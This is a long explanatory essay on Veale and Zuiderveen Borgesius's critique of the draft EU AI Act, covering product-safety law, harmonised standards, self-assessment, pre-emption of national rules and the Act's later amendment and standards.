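# Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius on the Draft EU AI Act: The Argument of "Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act" and What Became of It

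## The paper, the draft Act and the product-safety law behind it

*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) is an article by the legal scholars Michael Veale of University College London and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius of Radboud University. It examines the law on artificial intelligence that the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed on 21 April 2021 (the "draft Act"). The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reworked the proposal over three years and passed it in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 (the "adopted Act"). Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that the Commission had taken a body of law made for goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices and used it to protect people's fundamental rights, for which it was poorly suited.

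Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius posted the first version of the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 8 July 2021, eleven weeks after the proposal came out. The journal *Computer Law Review International* published it the same year (volume 22, issue 4, pages 97–112), and the authors last revised the preprint in June 2022. The sixteen-page paper both explains the proposal and critiques it. Most European technology lawyers are familiar with data protection law but know very little EU product law. The authors wanted to open the debate to people with relevant expertise who would struggle to apply it to a proposal that was at times "arcane".

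### The draft Act and its legal basis

The draft Act treated AI systems differently according to the risk they posed. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius sort its rules into four levels.

| Level of risk | What it covered | Legal consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Two kinds of manipulative system; social scoring by public authorities; live biometric identification, such as facial recognition, by police in public places | A ban, with exceptions for some police uses |
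| High | AI in products already subject to EU safety law; AI for particular uses in eight areas, among them hiring, education, public benefits, policing and border control | Detailed requirements, to be met before sale |
| Limited | Chatbots, emotion recognition, biometric categorisation, deepfakes | A duty to tell people |
| Minimal | Everything else | No duties, only voluntary codes of conduct |

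Most of the draft Act dealt with the high-risk level, where most duties fell on the "provider", meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. The Commission could later add new high-risk uses, but only within the existing eight areas.

The EU can pass laws only where its treaties give it the power. For nearly all of the draft Act, the Commission relied on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to align national laws so that the internal market works better. It based the rules on police biometrics on Article 16, which concerns data protection. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds the EU's institutions but gives them no new power to legislate. A single AI law covering both companies and public bodies therefore had to be written mostly as a law about trade.

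That choice affected how far member states could go with rules of their own, and it was a poor fit for some of the systems covered. Cserne, Ducato and Živković, in *Commentary to the Commission's proposal for the "AI Act"*, a consultation response from the University of Aberdeen, pointed out that many high-risk uses, such as those in law enforcement, take place outside any market. They feared that the market framing would obscure the aim of protecting rights. *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025), from an Irish research centre, raises a sharper form of this concern about the adopted Act. It says that every measure to protect a fundamental right other than privacy will apparently have to be weighed against the free movement of AI systems.

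### How the New Legislative Framework works

The high-risk rules follow the New Legislative Framework (NLF), the EU's common model for product-safety laws. Smuha and Yeung recount in *The European Union's AI Act* that authorities used to write detailed technical specifications into legislation, often with unwieldy results. In 1985 the EU switched to a "New Approach", under which the law contains only broad requirements and leaves the technical detail to standards. A 2008 legislative package turned this into the NLF, and much of the draft Act's wording comes straight from a decision in that package.

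A toy trampoline shows how the model works. EU toy-safety law sets broad "essential requirements" for toys, and a European standards body spells them out in a technical standard, in this case EN 71-14:2018. If the manufacturer follows the standard, authorities presume that the trampoline meets the requirements that the standard covers. The manufacturer can instead interpret the law for itself. Either way, it must carry out a conformity assessment, which means checking the product and its paperwork against the requirements. For some more sensitive products, it must also bring in a notified body, an accredited and usually private certifier. The manufacturer then signs a declaration, puts the CE mark on the trampoline and may sell it throughout the EU. National market surveillance authorities monitor products on sale and can demand information, impose penalties and pull a product from the market.

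The draft Act treated software that ranks job applicants much like the trampoline. Its provider had to run a risk management system, use training data of sufficient quality, keep technical documentation, and build in logging and human oversight. The software also had to be accurate and secure enough for its purpose. CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations, were expected to write the detailed standards. The provider would then assess its own system, enter it in a public EU database, apply the CE mark and start selling. If the provider later found risks or breaches, it had to tell the market surveillance authority.

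By contrast, a company cannot sell a new medicine until a public authority, such as the European Medicines Agency, has itself examined and approved it. Under the NLF, the maker vouches for the product, and the state usually checks it only once it is on sale. Smuha and Yeung argue that this makes the adopted Act "permissive rather than precautionary". Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found one exception to this model in the draft. A public body would carry out any outside check of certain biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities.

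### Does product law fit fundamental rights?

In their conclusion, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe the draft as "stitched together from 1980s product safety regulation", fundamental rights protection, surveillance law and consumer protection law. The bans on manipulation resemble the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. The requirement that a judge or an independent authority approve police use of live biometrics resembles rules in state surveillance law. The rules for high-risk systems and almost all of the enforcement system come from product safety law.

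Borrowing of this kind is normal in legislation, but Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius objected that the pieces changed their meaning, or stopped working, once the Commission had combined them. In data protection law, for example, they write that human review of an automated decision typically concerns the dignity of the individual affected. In the draft Act, human oversight became a risk-reduction measure that the provider designs into the system and describes in the instructions. The organisation using the system only had to follow those instructions, so a provider willing to accept more risk could require very little oversight. Earlier NLF laws had never placed duties on users after installation or first use, so they offered little guidance on how to regulate an employer or a welfare office.

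Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius called the draft a "world-first attempt at horizontal regulation of AI systems", meaning one law across all sectors. They considered three of its features sensible: different requirements for different levels of risk, the existence of outright prohibitions, and the public database, which would let outsiders examine what was on the market.

There is a serious case for the product model. The EU's 2008 decision rests on the idea that a manufacturer, with its detailed knowledge of design and production, is "best placed to carry out the complete conformity assessment procedure". Smuha and Yeung, who are critics, give a similar rationale: firms differ, so the law can set the goals and let each firm build controls that suit its operations. This applies to AI at least as well as to lifts, since the provider holds the training data and the test results. Common rules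 also benefit the single market. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius grant that EU action against fragmented national rules "seems defensible" for high-risk systems, where the requirements may be complex. The Aberdeen group, despite its worries, welcomed that the Commission was building on existing product law.

The best reply to the critics draws on the rest of EU law. In *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, the American law professors Kaminski and Selbst (2026) point out that the adopted Act operates alongside the Charter, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. Some of these laws already give people rights and remedies, which Kaminski and Selbst think partly justifies an AI law that concentrates on managing risk. A contributor to Oxford Law Blogs (2025) similarly urged readers to take the Act on its own institutional terms.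 On that reading, the Act is a set of administrative tools for coordinating 27 legal systems, presented in the language of rights, and anyone who expects a bill of rights will misread it.

The first objection to protecting fundamental rights through product-safety law concerns measurement. The adopted Act defines "risk" as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and a provider must reduce the remaining risk to an "acceptable" level. Engineers can do this for a machine or a chemical because they can measure the hazard. Smuha and Yeung doubt that anyone can do it for a fundamental right. To decide whether a benefits agency's software violates the right to privacy, a court asks whether there was an interference and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. The answer depends on the particular right and setting, and no engineering test can supply it. Kaminski and Selbst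 add that the usual question in EU law is whether someone has violated a right, whereas product law accepts some harm and provides for recalls afterwards.

Smuha and Yeung also cite evidence that the model fails at its original task. Over two years, toy recalls were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU, where makers certify their own toys, than in the United States, where an independent party must verify them. In France, about 40,000 women received breast implants from the company PIP that contained industrial silicone. The implants carried the CE mark, and a reputable German notified body had certified them. It could do so because the procedure PIP had chosen involved auditing the company's quality system and did not require inspecting the implants. The toy figures are weaker evidence than they seem, since recalls also rise when authorities search harder. The PIP case is a failure of outside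 certification, so it does not show that outside certification would have fixed the AI Act. Both cases also concern physical safety, where the defect was at least measurable. They give reason to distrust CE marks in general but do not settle whether product law can protect rights.

Almada and Petit (2025) argue more moderately in *The EU AI Act* that combining product safety with fundamental rights can fail if it ignores the structural differences between the two traditions, which leaves room for careful implementation to make it work. Their view seems more accurate than saying the two are simply incompatible. A provider that documents its data and tests for bias may well prevent some discrimination, even though no standard can define discrimination exhaustively. But product law cannot decide the hard cases or give the injured person a remedy.

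The defenders have largely conceded that narrower point. If the Act is tolerable because other laws protect rights, then the protection comes from those laws rather than from the Act's product-safety part, and much depends on whether they are enough. The Commission gave up on a proposed directive on AI liability in February 2025. Kaminski and Selbst are not confident that the other laws are enough, and they fear that the Act could end up hollow, "leaving real human rights work to other EU laws and institutions".

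According to Smuha and Yeung, neither the Parliament nor the Council tried to abandon the product-safety model, although the Parliament pushed for remedies and for assessments of the impact on fundamental rights. The adopted Act makes explicit the fiction that AI systems are products. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that, under Article 74(1), authorities must read the word "product" in the EU's market surveillance law as including every AI system that the Act covers.

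### Reception and influence

The first substantial review came from Margot Kaminski, a law professor in Colorado, on 25 October 2021 in the online journal Jotwell. She called the article "helpful and evenhanded" and "a much-needed guide". Her praise should be discounted somewhat, because Jotwell, in full *The Journal of Things We Like (Lots)*, publishes reviews of work its reviewers like, and because the article's acknowledgements mention a workshop she had convened. Her one reservation concerned the lack of complaint rights for affected people, which Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius treated mainly as bad regulatory design because it left nobody to push a passive regulator into action. Kaminski wrote that the absence of individual rights was "more shocking" to a reader used to the GDPR, and she wanted to know whether it was a real problem or whether other EU laws filled the gap.

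Her later article with Selbst partly answers this question. Other laws fill part of the gap, but someone whose complaint arises only under the AI Act will find it harder to reach the EU's Court of Justice than someone with a complaint under the GDPR. That court has often enforced data protection when regulators hesitated.

People had downloaded the paper from the research archive SSRN 7,331 times by June 2026. Its audience went beyond lawyers. *Demystifying the Draft EU AI Act* (2024), a blog post on putting the Act into practice, called it "a real eye-opener". Kaminski and Selbst cite it repeatedly. So do Cserne and colleagues, whose citation is the closest to the legislative process because they were responding to the Commission's consultation. They quote its remark that the proposal mixed the reduction of trade barriers with concerns about fundamental rights. They also cite it on harms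 that build up gradually and on European firms that sell abroad what the EU bans at home.

A citation in a consultation response shows that the argument reached the Commission, but not that anyone acted on it. Later changes that the paper had called for are also weak evidence of its influence, because others had called for them too. For instance, the adopted Act allows people to complain to a market surveillance authority, which the draft did not. But the EU's data protection authorities had criticised the missing rights and remedies in a joint opinion of 18 June 2021, three weeks before the paper appeared, and Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius cite that opinion. The European consumer organisation BEUC also wanted remedies. Madiega (2024), in *Artificial intelligence act*, a briefing from the Parliament's research service, describes many critics asking for stronger enforcement and more democratic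 participation, and attributes the objections to the risk levels to other groups of academics.

Personal contacts are another possible route. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thank Lilian Edwards, a British law professor, among those who commented on the paper or discussed it with them. In March 2022 Edwards published *Expert opinion* with the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation in London, together with a briefing for EU policymakers. This shows only that people connected with the paper were talking to EU policymakers.

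No source shows that a legislator changed the text because of the paper. Kaminski and Selbst come closest to a causal account when they remark that several provisions on fundamental rights went into the Act in response to "data protection regulators and other critics". Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius were certainly among the other critics, but it is impossible to say how much their article contributed alongside a regulators' opinion that came first and carried official weight.

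## Harmonised standards and self-assessment

The European Commission's *AI Act* web page lists CV-sorting software as an example of high-risk AI. Suppose a small company sells a program that scores job applicants. Under the draft Act, the company would have gone through the six steps below, none of which required anyone outside the company to examine the program.

| Step | What the company does | Outside check before sale |
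|---|---|---|
| Classification | Decides whether the program's purpose is on the high-risk list | None |
| Requirements | Manages risks, chooses training data, writes the technical documentation, designs logging and human oversight | None |
| Standard | Follows a harmonised standard or interprets the requirements itself | None: CEN and CENELEC write standards but do not inspect products |
| Self-assessment | Checks its quality management system, documentation and monitoring plan | None |
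| Declaration and CE mark | Signs that the program conforms and marks it | None |
| Registration | Enters the program in the EU database | The public can read the entry, but not the technical documentation |

The company would have had broad freedom to decide what the requirements meant. The draft required training data to be "free of errors and complete". Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that real datasets often fall far short of that. But a recital softened the requirement, so the data only had to be good enough for the system's purpose, and the company would have judged for itself whether it was.

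It would also have tested for itself whether the program marked down applicants from ethnic minorities. This is difficult without data on ethnicity, which the GDPR restricts, so the draft gave providers of high-risk systems special permission to use such data. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that providers of other systems got no such permission. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the adopted Act (the "2026 amendment"), extended the permission to those providers and to "deployers", the organisations that use AI systems professionally.

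### Voluntary in law, hard to avoid in practice

As with the toy trampoline, a provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity", while one that interprets the law itself has to defend its reading if an authority challenges it. For a small company with no legal department, buying the standard is cheaper and safer.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius add that the essential requirements in product laws are often too vague to apply directly. Article 9(3) of the draft required even providers that did not follow harmonised standards to take relevant ones into account. They cite the legal scholar Harm Schepel, who called the idea that such standards are voluntary "pure fiction". They conclude that standardisation is arguably "where the real rule-making in the Draft AI Act will ...".

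The draft's own text left a lot open, including what counted as effective human oversight. For the hiring program, it could mean that a recruiter reads every rejected CV, reads a sample of them, or only looks over the final ranking. A standard might specify which, and otherwise the provider's instructions would. Since the draft bound the employer only to follow those instructions, an employer told to review the top twenty candidates would have complied by reviewing those twenty, regardless of what happened to the rest.

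An earlier, stricter version of the proposal, leaked in 2021, required providers to specify organisational measures so that the person overseeing a system could reject its output "without any reason to fear negative consequences", and it obliged users to follow those measures. The Commission dropped these requirements from the published draft and stressed the user's discretion instead. The need for competence, training and authority remained only in a recital, which explains a law but creates no duties.

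Article 26 of the adopted Act turned that recital into a duty. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. An employer therefore has this duty even if the provider specifies no oversight measures. But Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, and the protection against negative consequences was never restored, so a junior recruiter with the authority to overrule the program may still expect trouble for doing so too often.

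Standards are unlikely to close this gap. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission said that one item on its checklist for reviewing draft standards is that their requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. A standard can require a button for overriding a score, but whether recruiters feel able to press it depends on their employer.

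### Who takes part

If standards contain the real rules, it matters who writes them. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius doubted that the people most affected by AI would have much say in such a body. Consumer organisations lack the resources to follow the technical negotiations. Most affected communities have no experience of standardisation, and some have no organisation to represent them at EU level.

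Elected politicians have little control either. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, the European Parliament or a member state can object that the standard does not meet the law's requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference, so the Parliament has no binding veto.

The usual reply is that standards can include safeguards for rights if a wider range of people helps to write them, and there has been some progress. The EU funds four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment in standardisation, and all four follow the work of JTC 21. Small Business Standards chairs the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group and, according to CEN-CENELEC's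 *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, helped from the beginning to shape EN 18286, the first standard written for the Act. Groups working on children's rights and equality also take part.

These groups have modest resources, though. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) €366,000, and these grants cover work on standards of every kind. The Commission acknowledges that long procedures, cost and a lack of specialist skills still hold such groups back. They can comment and persuade, but the national standards bodies vote.

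Outsiders cannot easily tell how large a part industry plays. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, says that large technology companies dominate JTC 21. The Commission answered with a questionnaire, launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. This is weak evidence because the Commission has no official statistics, the committee's membership list omits employers, and an independent expert may be a consultant with industry clients. The committee's code of conduct also restricts participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation. Even ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), meant to draw more people into the work, carries a notice that ongoing projects are confidential.

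### Can the EU leave this to private bodies?

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also objected that the draft "might plant a constitutional bomb under the New Legislative Framework" by bringing fundamental rights into product law.

The objection starts from *Meroni*, a pair of judgments from 1958. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had let private bodies run a scheme for scrap metal, and an Italian steel company challenged the charges they imposed. The Court of Justice ruled that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers under its own supervision, but not wide discretion, because that would let bodies make policy when the treaty gave them no such role.

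The New Legislative Framework avoids this problem only if harmonised standards are private, voluntary, technical documents. Once a court treats them as public rules, someone can ask who authorised CEN and CENELEC to make them. Even a toy standard involves a judgment about how much risk is acceptable, and a standard setting the permissible difference in scores between male and female job applicants would involve a much more political judgment.

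In 2021 Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius saw the Court moving slowly in this direction and cited *Fra.bo* (2012). In that case, a private German association had refused to certify an Italian company's pipe fittings, and German law presumed that fittings with the association's certificate were compliant. The Court held that the association had to respect the EU's rules on free movement of goods, as a state would. The case only partly supports their view, because it concerned a national body and a barrier to trade, and the Court did not adopt its Advocate General's firmer reasoning about private bodies taking over public rule-making.

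Two other judgments bear more directly on harmonised standards. *James Elliott Construction* (2016) arose from a building in Ireland that cracked because of defective stone fill. The Court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once its reference is published in the Official Journal, so the Court can interpret it. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two organisations asked the Commission for copies of four standards, most of them on toy safety, and the Commission refused on grounds that included copyright. The Court ruled that the public interest in free access to the law required disclosure. Standards usually cost money. The German standards body, DIN, charged at least €149.80 for the draft of EN 18286 (DIN, 2026).

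These rulings support the premise that harmonised standards are law, but the Court did not find an unlawful delegation in either case. *James Elliott* also offers a defence against that charge, because the Court stressed that the Commission initiates, manages and monitors the development of the standards. If the Commission is in control, CEN and CENELEC are closer to supervised contractors than to legislators.

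The Commission's reply to the Ombudsman gives some solid evidence of how much control it has. Seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The Commission also refused to accept an existing international standard for AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, as a way of meeting the Act's rules on quality management, because the standard's concept of risk was too different from the Act's.

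Yet the Commission also wrote that it may not interfere with a standard's technical content if that content meets the law's requirements. This division of labour works for the strength of a lift cable but is much harder to maintain for hiring software, where the choice of a statistical test for bias partly decides what counts as fair treatment. The delegation argument is strongest for such standards, and the Court has not yet ruled on one.

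### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In September 2025 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry into the AI standards. Corporate Europe Observatory had complained, relying on both *James Elliott* and *Public.Resource.Org*, and wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the committee's minutes and its working documents.

The Commission replied that a draft standard is not yet law, so the Court's ruling on access does not apply to it, and that disclosure would damage the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. In a letter of 30 April 2026, the European Ombudsman observed that the Court had not decided whether the public may see agendas, minutes and lists of participants. Early access matters because people can influence a standard only while it is a draft.

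She closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), which summarises the decision, she concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that its review of their work was meaningful. Her office had inspected the Commission's internal documents, so these conclusions count against the harshest version of the criticism. She still suggested that the Commission press the standards bodies to be more open, and the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), a news item of 27 November, led with that suggestion. Her suggestions are not binding, and her finding of no maladministration does not settle whether the delegation is lawful.

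Adach (2026) reports in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* that the Commission has proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 regulation on European standardisation, so the rules underlying harmonised standards may change.

### Why outside certifiers might never be needed

The draft Act devoted pages to certifiers called notified bodies, but Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found almost no situation in which the Act's own rules would require an AI provider to use one. Providers of hiring, education or credit-scoring systems could always assess themselves. AI in a medical device or a lift would go to a notified body only if the law on that product already required it.

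The one exception to self-assessment was remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, and it was temporary. Once harmonised standards covered these systems, a provider that followed them could assess itself. The Commission hoped to have the standards ready before the law applied, in which case the exception would never have taken effect. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius saw a further drawback to self-assessment. Certifiers examine many companies and can tell regulators and standards bodies which rules are not working, but that information is lost if nobody uses certifiers.

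In recital 64 of the draft, the Commission justified limiting outside checks "at least in an initial phase" on the grounds that professional certifiers had experience with product safety, while standalone AI systems posed different kinds of risk. This is a reasonable point. An auditor who knows lifts has no special insight into discrimination in hiring, and a certificate from someone who cannot judge the system would give false assurance. But the same point counts against self-assessment, since a small software company may have no more expertise in discrimination than the auditor.

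Other critics, including the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, think that the high-risk rules already demand too much of providers. Mandatory audits would add to the cost. The two criticisms are compatible, because rules can be demanding and still go unchecked. Such rules most burden the companies that take them seriously, while a careless competitor can sign the same declaration without following the rules.

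The adopted Act kept this structure and adjusted three of its articles:

- **Article 40** retains the presumption of conformity. It adds that those who take part in standardisation must seek a balanced representation of interests and the effective participation of all relevant stakeholders.
- **Article 41** lets the Commission write "common specifications", its own substitute for standards. Under the draft it could do so whenever it considered the standards missing or insufficient. The 2024 text makes this a last resort, for example when the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deal inadequately with fundamental rights. A provider that departs from common specifications must show that its own solution is at least equivalent.
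- **Article 43** leaves hiring software to self-assessment. It keeps the biometric exception and the way out of it, although the biometric category now also includes emotion recognition and some forms of biometric categorisation. The Commission can extend outside checks to the other listed uses later, as it could have under the draft.

Article 41 lets the Commission take over rule-making when private standards bodies fail, which partly answers the paper's argument about delegation. So far the Commission has not wanted to use this power.

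### Late standards and a postponed law

In 2021 the Commission expected the first standards to appear in the Official Journal in 2024 or 2025. It sent CEN and CENELEC its first request on 22 May 2023, before the Act had passed. The two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Kroet (2025) reported in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* that they expected to need until 2026.

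That October their boards took exceptional measures, set out in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards available by the end of 2026. This may have been the quickest way to finish, but it did not help groups that were not yet taking part.

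The Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it was concerned about the delay and was considering guidance to fill the gaps, but had no plans for common specifications. The legislators instead changed the timetable through an amendment, which the Parliament approved on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. The amending regulation is dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later.

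| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The postponement is the best evidence for what Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had said about standards. If providers could readily comply by reading the requirements themselves, late standards would have been an inconvenience and no reason to delay the law. But the amendment's second recital cites the late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. It also cites member states' delays in setting up their authorities and conformity assessment systems, so the standards were not the only cause.

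CEN and CENELEC approved EN 18286:2026 in June. The Commission then cited it in the Official Journal, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers how providers organise responsibilities, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. Companies know this kind of standard well. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius noted that more than a million organisations worldwide held certificates under ISO 9001, the general quality management standard. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes EN 18286 as one of the first in a set of standards, with others to cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging.

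For the company with the hiring program, EN 18286 therefore sets out how to run its compliance work but not how much bias is too much. It is too early to know whether the private bodies will set that limit or leave it to each provider.

The new dates also affect the prediction about notified bodies. If the rules had applied in August 2026, providers of facial recognition would have had no harmonised standards to follow and would have needed a notified body to check their systems. They now have until December 2027. If the remaining standards are in place by then, they too will be able to assess their own systems from the day the rules apply.

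## Maximum harmonisation and the limits on national law

A member state that finds the EU's standards too weak, or self-assessment too lax, might want to pass a stricter law of its own. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought the draft Act could prevent this, even for AI systems on which the draft imposed no duties.

A member state's freedom to make its own rules on a subject depends on how completely EU law harmonises it. Suppose an EU law requires companies to test hiring software for bias once a year. Under minimum harmonisation, France could require more frequent tests, such as one every three months, but not fewer. Under maximum harmonisation, France could require neither more nor less, and would have to allow the sale of any software that passes the yearly test. Under partial harmonisation, EU law settles some aspects of a subject and leaves the rest to member states. France could not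 change the bias test, but it could still require employers to tell applicants about the software.

When EU law fully harmonises a subject, lawyers say it "occupies the field" and pre-empts national law. National courts and authorities must then disapply any conflicting national rule, which means they may not enforce it even though it has not been repealed.

### How the draft could block national rules

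The argument starts from the draft's broad scope. Article 1 provided for harmonised rules on the sale and use of "AI systems", not only high-risk ones. The draft defined these systems as software that pursued objectives set by humans, generated content, predictions, recommendations or decisions, and used a technique from a list that included logical and statistical approaches. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought this definition might not cover all software but captured some features of most of it.

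The draft's duties were much narrower, since nearly all concerned high-risk systems. Yet its first recital referred to preventing member states from restricting the use of AI systems unless the regulation explicitly authorised them to. A state might therefore be unable to regulate a program on which the EU had imposed no requirements. Earlier laws under the New Legislative Framework did not typically harmonise areas in which they set no requirements. They dealt with different levels of risk by varying how demanding the conformity assessment was.

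Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius were confident that the draft fully harmonised the marketing of every AI system, but they found its effect on national rules about use unclear. They reasoned that the draft could not be a general minimum-harmonisation law, because the Court of Justice does not allow those under Article 114, so it had to be either maximum or partial harmonisation. However, they also quoted the legal scholar Stephen Weatherill, who calls the case law on minimum harmonisation "a mess".

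| National rule on | High-risk systems | Other systems |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Blocked, apart from narrow treaty exceptions | Blocked in the same way, although the EU set almost no requirements |
| Use | States could add duties for users, because Article 29(2) preserved them | Unclear, because no clause preserved national rules |

### The *Philip Morris* ruling

The closest precedent is *Philip Morris* (2016), in which tobacco companies challenged an EU directive on tobacco products before an English court, which referred the case to the Court of Justice. Article 24(2) let member states add "further requirements" to standardise packaging. The companies, Ireland and the British government all read this as covering every aspect of packaging, including those the directive had already harmonised. If so, states could replace the EU's rules with their own, and Article 114 could not be the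 provision's legal basis.

The Court agreed that the wide reading would conflict with the treaty. But the wording was ambiguous, and in such cases the Court prefers a meaning that keeps the law valid. It held that states could add requirements only on aspects of packaging that the directive had not harmonised. For example, states could regulate the colour of packs but could not change the size of health warnings, which the directive fixed.

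The text of the directive supported this solution. Its stated aim was to align national laws on "certain" aspects of labelling and packaging. One recital named colour as an area where states could go further, and another left them free to set their own rules on aspects the directive did not regulate.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found no comparable wording in the draft Act. The only similar clause was Article 29(2), which preserved other national duties for users of high-risk systems. Oddly, this gave member states clearer permission to add rules where the EU already had many than where it had almost none.

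Other passages in *Philip Morris* could support either side. The Court said that differences between national laws justify legislation under Article 114 only if they obstruct trade or are likely to. A member state could argue that the EU therefore had no power to block rules that barely affect trade, such as limits on chatbots in its own state schools. But the Court also said that a harmonising law may consist of requiring every state to allow a product's sale. So an EU law is not invalid merely because it protects the sale of a product without regulating it.

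Even if the Court read the draft as partial harmonisation, companies could still challenge national limits on the use of a product under the treaty's free-movement rules. Such a limit counts as a barrier to trade if it substantially impedes access to the market, because people have little interest in buying a product they cannot use. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius cite cases on an Italian ban on motorcycles towing trailers and Swedish restrictions on jet-skis. A state can defend a limit as serving the public interest, as Italy did successfully on road-safety grounds. But the state has to justify the rule, and the Court has become more demanding about proportionality and legal certainty.

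Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius were especially worried about AI that manages employees, because in *Viking* and *Laval*, two much-criticised cases from 2007, the Court of Justice had used free-movement law against collective action by trade unions. They conceded that national rules can be challenged under free-movement law wherever EU law does not fully harmonise a subject, so this risk was not a defect of the draft. A clause in the AI Act preserving national powers therefore cannot by itself guarantee that a national rule survives.

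### French transparency rules and a carbon limit

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius give France's rules on public-sector algorithms as an example of existing law at risk. Under a 2016 law and a 2017 decree, a French public body must tell people when it has used an algorithm to reach a decision about them. If they ask, the body must explain how far the algorithm contributed, which data it used and how it weighted them.

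Suppose a French town uses statistical software to score applications for market-stall permits. Under the draft, the software would probably have been an AI system but not a high-risk one, so neither the town nor its supplier would have had any duties. If the draft fully harmonised the use of AI systems, a supplier whose software could not produce the explanation French law requires might have argued that the French rule was an unauthorised restriction. If the draft harmonised only particular matters, the rule would probably have survived, because the draft's disclosure duties concerned things like chatbots and deepfakes, not administrative decisions. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius claimed only that the position was uncertain, which seems right.

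A national limit on AI's carbon emissions would have been harder to defend. If Denmark banned the sale of AI systems whose training had emitted more than a set amount of carbon, it would be restricting marketing and would need the Commission's approval under Article 114(5). That article requires scientific evidence and an environmental problem specific to the country. Climate change is not specific to Denmark, so the request would probably fail. A cap on the energy that Danish companies use to run AI would restrict use instead, and it is unclear whether that would be allowed. Denmark's safest option would probably be a limit on all data centres, since such a law would not single out AI.

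### The cliff edge

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius described a "cliff edge" between high-risk systems, which faced some rules, and all other systems, which faced practically none. The permit software had to meet none of the requirements that hiring software had to meet in full, and the member state might have been unable to add any, even though a trader who loses a permit because of a biased score may lose their livelihood.

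The draft's permission to use sensitive data for detecting bias also applied only to providers of high-risk systems. The draft encouraged other providers to follow the high-risk requirements voluntarily, but it did not permit them to use the sensitive data they might need to check for discrimination.

The adopted Act kept this limit until the 2026 amendment added Article 4a, which extended the permission to other providers and to deployers. Recital 9 contains an example much like the market-stall software, in which biased tools for assessing permit or licence applications can effectively prevent some groups from using public services.

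An organisation may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must secure the data, delete them once it has corrected the bias, and record why it needed them. For the newly included organisations, the suspected bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. According to Mondaq, the EU's data protection authorities recommended in January 2026 that the permission apply only where the risk of harm from bias was "sufficiently serious". The final text does not include that threshold.

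Under the amendment, providers of high-risk systems must look for bias, but Article 4a expressly creates no such obligation for the others. The town and its supplier may test the permit software but do not have to. The amendment also forbids organisations to pass the data to other parties. This closes a gap that Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had pointed out in the draft, which might have let data brokers collect ethnicity data for small providers.

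### The case for a single set of rules

Defenders of pre-emption can argue that if every member state set its own bias test, a small provider of hiring software might need 27 versions of its product, which a large competitor could more easily afford. Companies interviewed for *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) said that a single framework helps to create common standards and a level playing field across member states. *Philip Morris* also confirms that the EU may act before trade barriers appear, if they are likely.

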